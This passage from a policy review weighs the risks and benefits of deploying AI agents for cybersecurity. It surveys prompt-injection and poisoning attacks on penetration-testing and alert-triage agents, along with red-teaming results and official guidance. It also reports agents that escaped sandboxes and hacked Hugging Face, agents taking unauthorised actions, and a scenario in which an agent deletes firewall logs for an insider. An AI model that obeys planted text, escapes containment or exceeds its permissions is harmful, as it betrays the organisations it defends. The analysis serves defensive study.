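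A model's developer can sometimes observe more than the victim of an attack can. Google Cloud reports that a group it tracks as UNC2814 told a model to act as a security expert and help find flaws in internet routers. A router's owner would see only the eventual attack. But developers cannot see this activity when attackers run an open model on their own computers.

The evidence from 2025 is thinner. Pasquini and colleagues cite a September 2025 article about Villager, a Chinese AI penetration-testing tool with 11,000 downloads. Authorised testers, researchers and automated systems may account for many of those downloads, so the count is weak evidence of attacks.

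Harm from attackers who use agents is better documented than harm from hijacked agents. Check Point reports that one operator using AI broke into nine government agencies. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes an operator who used AI agents to develop ways around security software. Sophos analysts later linked this operator to ransomware and data theft. These cases show that real attackers use agents, but they do not show how those agents would respond to the traps that worked in laboratories.

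Fully autonomous attacks may still be uncommon. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (June 2026) concluded that attackers were not adopting fully autonomous hacking systems as expected and mainly used AI to speed up routine work. Since then, several more capable models have come out and criminals have started using ARTEX, so this may have changed.

### Why successful hijacks can go unseen

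A successful hijack can be very hard to notice. In Tenet's attack, the developer saw only what looked like harmless diagnostic output. If an agent closes an alert because of a false explanation, a person may never investigate it, because analysts rarely reopen alerts that an agent has dismissed. The company might discover the break-in months later without learning that planted text helped the intruder.

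The number of reported cases therefore depends heavily on the chance that a hijack becomes public. If each of *N* hijacks independently has a chance *q* of becoming public, about *qN* of them will. With five public cases, the estimated total would be about ten hijacks at *q* = 50%, but about 500 at *q* = 1%. With no public cases, the 95% upper limit would still be about 28 hijacks at *q* = 10%. Nobody knows *q* for security agents, but it is probably lower for false verdicts than for stolen passwords, whose later use may expose the theft.

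Better records would increase the number of attacks identified outside the laboratory. To trace a break-in to planted text, an investigator needs to know what the agent read and what it did next. The agent's harness can save both, but many tools may keep these records only briefly or not at all. Without them, it is hard to tell whether a stolen key was leaked by an agent, an employee or ordinary malware.

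Counts of detected attacks can include ones that never had a chance of working. Skynet, for example, would count as a malicious injection even though both models ignored it. When a filter blocks an attack, no one can tell whether the agent would have obeyed it unless someone replays the text to the same agent in a sandbox.

Most of these figures come from companies that sell protection. Tenet, for example, published its hijacking results along with a free tool to harden coding agents. The results may still be true, but these companies have a reason to choose the most alarming way of counting, and outsiders usually cannot inspect the data. Findings against a company's commercial interest deserve more weight. Examples include Check Point's report that Skynet's injection failed and Darktrace's statement that there were few confirmed victims.

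## Surveys, official advice and the dispute over deployment

Nobody knows how often real attackers hijack security agents, so a company deciding whether to use one has to rely partly on expert judgement. Reviews of the research describe what can go wrong, and government agencies recommend precautions. Experts disagree less about these risks and precautions than about whether defenders should use such agents at all. The AI Now Institute advises against many of the uses that AI developers and the US government promote.

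### Six kinds of attack on penetration-testing agents

In a September 2026 survey of 20 AI systems for penetration testing, Dev and Nath sort attacks into six categories and match each with a category of safeguards. Three categories concern the language model and apply to any program built on one, while the other three concern what the harness adds to make the model an agent, such as memory and tools.

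| Target | Example of an attack | Example of a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Planting text in the training data to create a hidden behaviour | Checking where the data came from |
| Fine-tuning | Tampering with the preference ratings used in training | Auditing later changes to the model |
| Text the model reads in use | Prompt injection or a false service banner | Filtering inputs and outputs |
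| Memory and stored knowledge | Poisoning documents that the agent will look up | Checking documents and watching for odd changes to memory |
| Communication between agents | Using one compromised agent to mislead the others | Authenticating messages |
| Tools | Tampering with a tool's description | Checking each tool call before it runs |

Dev and Nath warn that a defence against one category of attack can miss attacks that cross into another. An attack called STAC, for example, strings together tool calls that are individually harmless but do harm in sequence, so a safeguard that checks one call at a time would allow every step.

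The survey also rates each system's exposure to each category as high, medium or low. Dev and Nath based these ratings on published designs and did not attack the systems. They rated 15 of the 20 systems high for attacks through text the systems read while running. They rated CAI, which a hostile web page hijacked in 91% of attempts, high in all six categories.

The ratings are too rough to help anyone choose a system. The survey attributes exposure to training attacks mainly to the underlying model, yet it rates AutoAttacker medium and HackingBuddyGPT low for those attacks, though both run on GPT-4. A high rating is supposed to mean that a system has no reported protection, but CAI received one even though its developers had already published a four-layer defence. The categories are more useful because an operator can use them as a checklist.

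### Why safeguards for chat fall short

Dev and Nath's main claim is that safeguards designed for chatbots fail when a model can act. One reason is what they call policy proximity, where an authorised command and an unauthorised one can be almost identical. A command to attack 10.0.0.15 may be within the scope of a test, while the same command with 10.0.1.15 targets a stranger's machine. A chat filter that looks for harmful content would treat the two alike, so it either blocks both, including the legitimate test, or allows both.

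They therefore want safeguards based on what a command would do and whether the user authorised it. The success of Santos-Grueiro's authorisation check for malware analysers supports this approach, and Shah's finding that commercial filters missed nearly all the harmful repair advice in cloud logs also fits it.

The survey is less critical of individual safeguards. It lists DataSentinel as a method for protecting a model in use, although Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case. Dev and Nath acknowledge that no existing benchmark fully evaluates penetration-testing agents against their six categories, so operators can't yet compare complete defences.

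### How agents' security and their security work affect each other

In June 2026, Xu and colleagues reviewed both the security of agents and the use of agents for security. They searched seven databases, mainly for work published from 2022 to 2025, and favoured leading journals and conferences but also included influential preprints.

They argue that progress in each area drives the other. As agents become more capable, companies use them for more security work and attackers use them as weapons, so protecting agents becomes more important. Security work also produces data on real attacks that developers can use to make agents more robust. And because an agent is itself a computer system, methods for finding flaws in other systems can help find flaws in agents.

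OpenAI used an attacking model, GPT-Red, to train GPT-5.6, which is a good example of offensive skill improving resistance to attacks. There is less support for the idea that data from real attacks will also improve resistance, because many hijacks may go unnoticed and many tools may not record what their agents read. Xu and colleagues do not measure either effect.

The review also found that research on protecting prompts is well established, while research on groups of interacting agents is still exploratory. Most of the experiments on poisoned logs, false code comments and responsive decoys were published in 2026, after the period the review mainly covers.

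### What official bodies advise

Official advice mostly accepts that some attacks will get through. In the NCSC's December 2025 post, David C says that a language model may not be suitable for a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk. He recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do, and warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He bases this advice on reasoning about how models work and on published research, including CaMeL and the design patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.

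David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early failures may reveal the attack. This should work well for an agent with a routine job, but less well for a penetration-testing agent, whose legitimate exploits often fail.

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They also recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task needs, requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, and increasing an agent's independence in stages.

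Few security tasks are low-risk and non-sensitive. A penetration-testing agent runs exploits, and even an agent that only sorts alerts can dismiss a real intrusion. An organisation that followed this advice strictly would use security agents for very little.

The guidance supports its advice with invented scenarios. In one, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to also delete the firewall logs, and the agent complies because its permissions allow it. Such scenarios show why permissions matter, but not how often agents fail this way.

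The NCSC published further interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised or unintended actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC says organisations should not rely solely on a model's own safeguards. They should run higher-risk agents in sandboxes, block network connections by default where possible, prefer short-lived credentials, and be able to halt an agent immediately. The incidents show that agents can exceed their limits, but they are not direct evidence about attackers who plant text for agents to read.

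### NIST's tests and OWASP's ranking

The US standards institute, NIST, has published experiments on how to test agents, including a set that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tested them on other office tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one.

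CAISI also tried each of five malicious tasks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for at least one success in 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed, so some tasks must have been much harder for the attacker than others.

CAISI recommends writing attacks for the specific model, repeating each attack, and reporting results for each malicious task separately. An average across tasks can hide important differences, because sending a harmless email to a stranger matters far less than running a stranger's program. The model tested is now old, so the advice is more useful than the percentages.

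CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. They hijacked every model at least once, but far more attacks succeeded against some models than others, and more capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. An operator can therefore reduce the risk by choosing a model that has done well against skilled attackers.

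NIST is still gathering evidence on how to secure agents. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a notice asking companies and researchers for case studies and recommendations (Federal Register, 2026).

David C notes that OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, ranks prompt injection first among attacks to consider when building applications on language models. The six agencies' joint guidance also directs operators to OWASP's generative AI project when they plan for possible attacks. Operators can use the ranking to decide which attacks to consider first, but it doesn't estimate how likely an attack is to succeed.

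### The case against deployment

AI Now, whose researchers created Friendly Fire, goes further than the official bodies. AI Now Institute advises against letting an agent read untrusted data if any of these conditions applies:

- The agent can run arbitrary code.
- It has access to security-critical systems, including the machine it runs on.
- Its output goes into an automated process that doesn't check it, or informs decisions about security or safety.

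Almost every useful security agent meets at least one condition. Even a SOC agent that can only read logs informs decisions about security.

AI Now argues that language models can't distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions and that no change to the model will fix this. The Friendly Fire attack needed only the access the agent needed to do its job. An agent that couldn't run code would be safe from this attack but worse at testing software.

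AI Now expects other protections to fail too. A malicious program running in a sandbox can probe the sandbox for flaws. Requiring a person to approve every command removes much of the benefit of automation, and that person may stop reading carefully or may lack the expertise to recognise an attack. Many companies update their software libraries automatically. If a company has an agent check each update for malicious code, a doctored update could hijack the agent when no developer is watching.

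The condition about security decisions is well supported, because a sandbox can't correct a model's wrong conclusion. In the experiments, poisoned logs and false code comments led models to wrong conclusions, and these attacks didn't require running code.

In its policy summary, the AI Now Institute advises organisations not to use agentic AI in sensitive contexts such as cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. This broader recommendation has less support, because Friendly Fire provides little evidence about, for example, an agent that reads only a company's own code and can't run anything.

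AI Now also argued in July that AI's benefits to attackers were still unproven and so could not justify the added risk. This argument is much weaker now, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since solved the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, and criminals and spies have used the attack framework ARTEX.

### The case for rapid defensive use

Supporters of rapid deployment argue that attackers will benefit from AI whether or not defenders adopt it. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warns that models can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with minimal human input. If both sides can find the same flaw, defenders need to find and fix it first, and refusing to use AI makes that less likely without hindering attackers.

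On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order based partly on this reasoning. It directs federal agencies to expand their use of AI-enabled defensive tools and coordinate work on vulnerabilities (Mayer Brown, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). It also covers state and local authorities' access to such tools (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026).

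Only a month earlier, the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had co-written the guidance that advised limiting agents to low-risk tasks. An agency could follow both documents by choosing AI tools with little independence, but it would have to give up many of the uses that make agents attractive.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the project's first weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in important software. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations. OpenAI's Daybreak programme includes Patch the Planet, which helps open-source maintainers analyse flaws and develop and test patches.

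British officials also see benefits. *When AI leaves the lab* describes how government teams have used the newest models to scan public code repositories. In *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, Witts (2026) reports a senior NCSC official's account of models finding vulnerabilities that would previously have taken weeks or months.

The two sides are partly discussing different uses. Much of Glasswing involves companies scanning their own software, where an attacker has fewer opportunities to plant text than in an outside library. But a company's own software often includes such libraries, so some risk remains.

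### How much resistance is enough

AI Now is right that nobody can guarantee a model's resistance to prompt injection. The theoretical arguments support this, and participants in the public competition hijacked all 13 models at least once. But whether resistance is good enough to be useful depends on how often a model fails, and neither the arguments nor a single success against each model rules out a low enough failure rate in the future.

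Developers' measurements show progress, but veganmosfet's attack on Claude Opus 5 shows that a low average attack success rate can hide a serious weakness. The most useful missing evidence is a test in which independent attackers target the newest models during security work and can keep adapting their attacks.

The acceptable failure rate also depends on the job. A software company might accept a small chance of losing a disposable test machine, but a power grid operator shouldn't accept the same chance of losing control of the grid, even if the agent is otherwise useful.

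### How far to trust containment

Both sides accept that sandboxes can fail. The NCSC recommends them but warns that agents may find weaknesses in their own restrictions. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, broke out of their restrictions and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Published flaws in Claude Code's sandbox also support AI Now's concern.

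These failures are good reasons to use several independent limits, but they don't show that containment is useless. Friendly Fire ran the attacker's program but didn't attempt a sandbox escape, so it can't show how often one would succeed.

How fully an agent can be contained depends heavily on its job. An agent that reviews code can often work on a disposable machine, but one that disables compromised accounts needs some control over live systems. AI Now's objection is therefore stronger for automated response than for code review.

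### Flaws fixed and exposure added

The 10,000 vulnerabilities are strong evidence that agents can find flaws, but finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Anthropic had reported 1,596 of the flaws to open-source maintainers by 22 May, and the maintainers had fixed 97 of them, or about 6%. This count came weeks after the project started, so it probably understates how many the maintainers will eventually fix, and it leaves out flaws that partners fixed in their own products.

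Security writer Bruce Schneier objects in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic has withheld the details outsiders need to judge its results. Anthropic does publish a ledger of the flaws it reports, but Garrity (2026) points out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the company did not update it for about three months after releasing it in May.

Anthropic says that verifying, reporting and patching flaws now limit progress more than finding them does. This favours adding agents that help with repairs over adding more that only search. The NCSC similarly warned organisations in May not to rush into using AI to find vulnerabilities, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. It advised them to decide first what they want to achieve and whether AI is the best way to do it.

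A simple formula shows how the disagreements fit together. Suppose a review finds *n* serious flaws, maintainers fix a share *f* of them, and attackers would have used each fixed flaw for one break-in with probability *e*. The review itself has a chance *h* of being hijacked, and containment makes a share *c* of hijacks harmless. If all break-ins do equal damage, the expected number that the review prevents, minus the number it causes, is

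*nfe* − *h*(1 − *c*)

With *n* = 2, *e* = 1%, *h* = 0.1% and no containment, the review prevents 0.02 break-ins on average and causes 0.001 if maintainers fix both flaws, a ratio of 20 to 1. If they fix only 6% of such flaws, it prevents 0.0012, and the ratio falls to 1.2 to 1. Containment that makes 90% of hijacks harmless would raise that lower ratio to 12 to 1.

These values are hypothetical, and nobody has measured *e* and *h* for the same set of reviews. The benefits and risks may also fall on different people. When a company reviews an open-source library, everyone who uses the library benefits from the repairs, but only the company bears the immediate risk of a hijack, so it might reasonably decide against a review that would be worthwhile for society.
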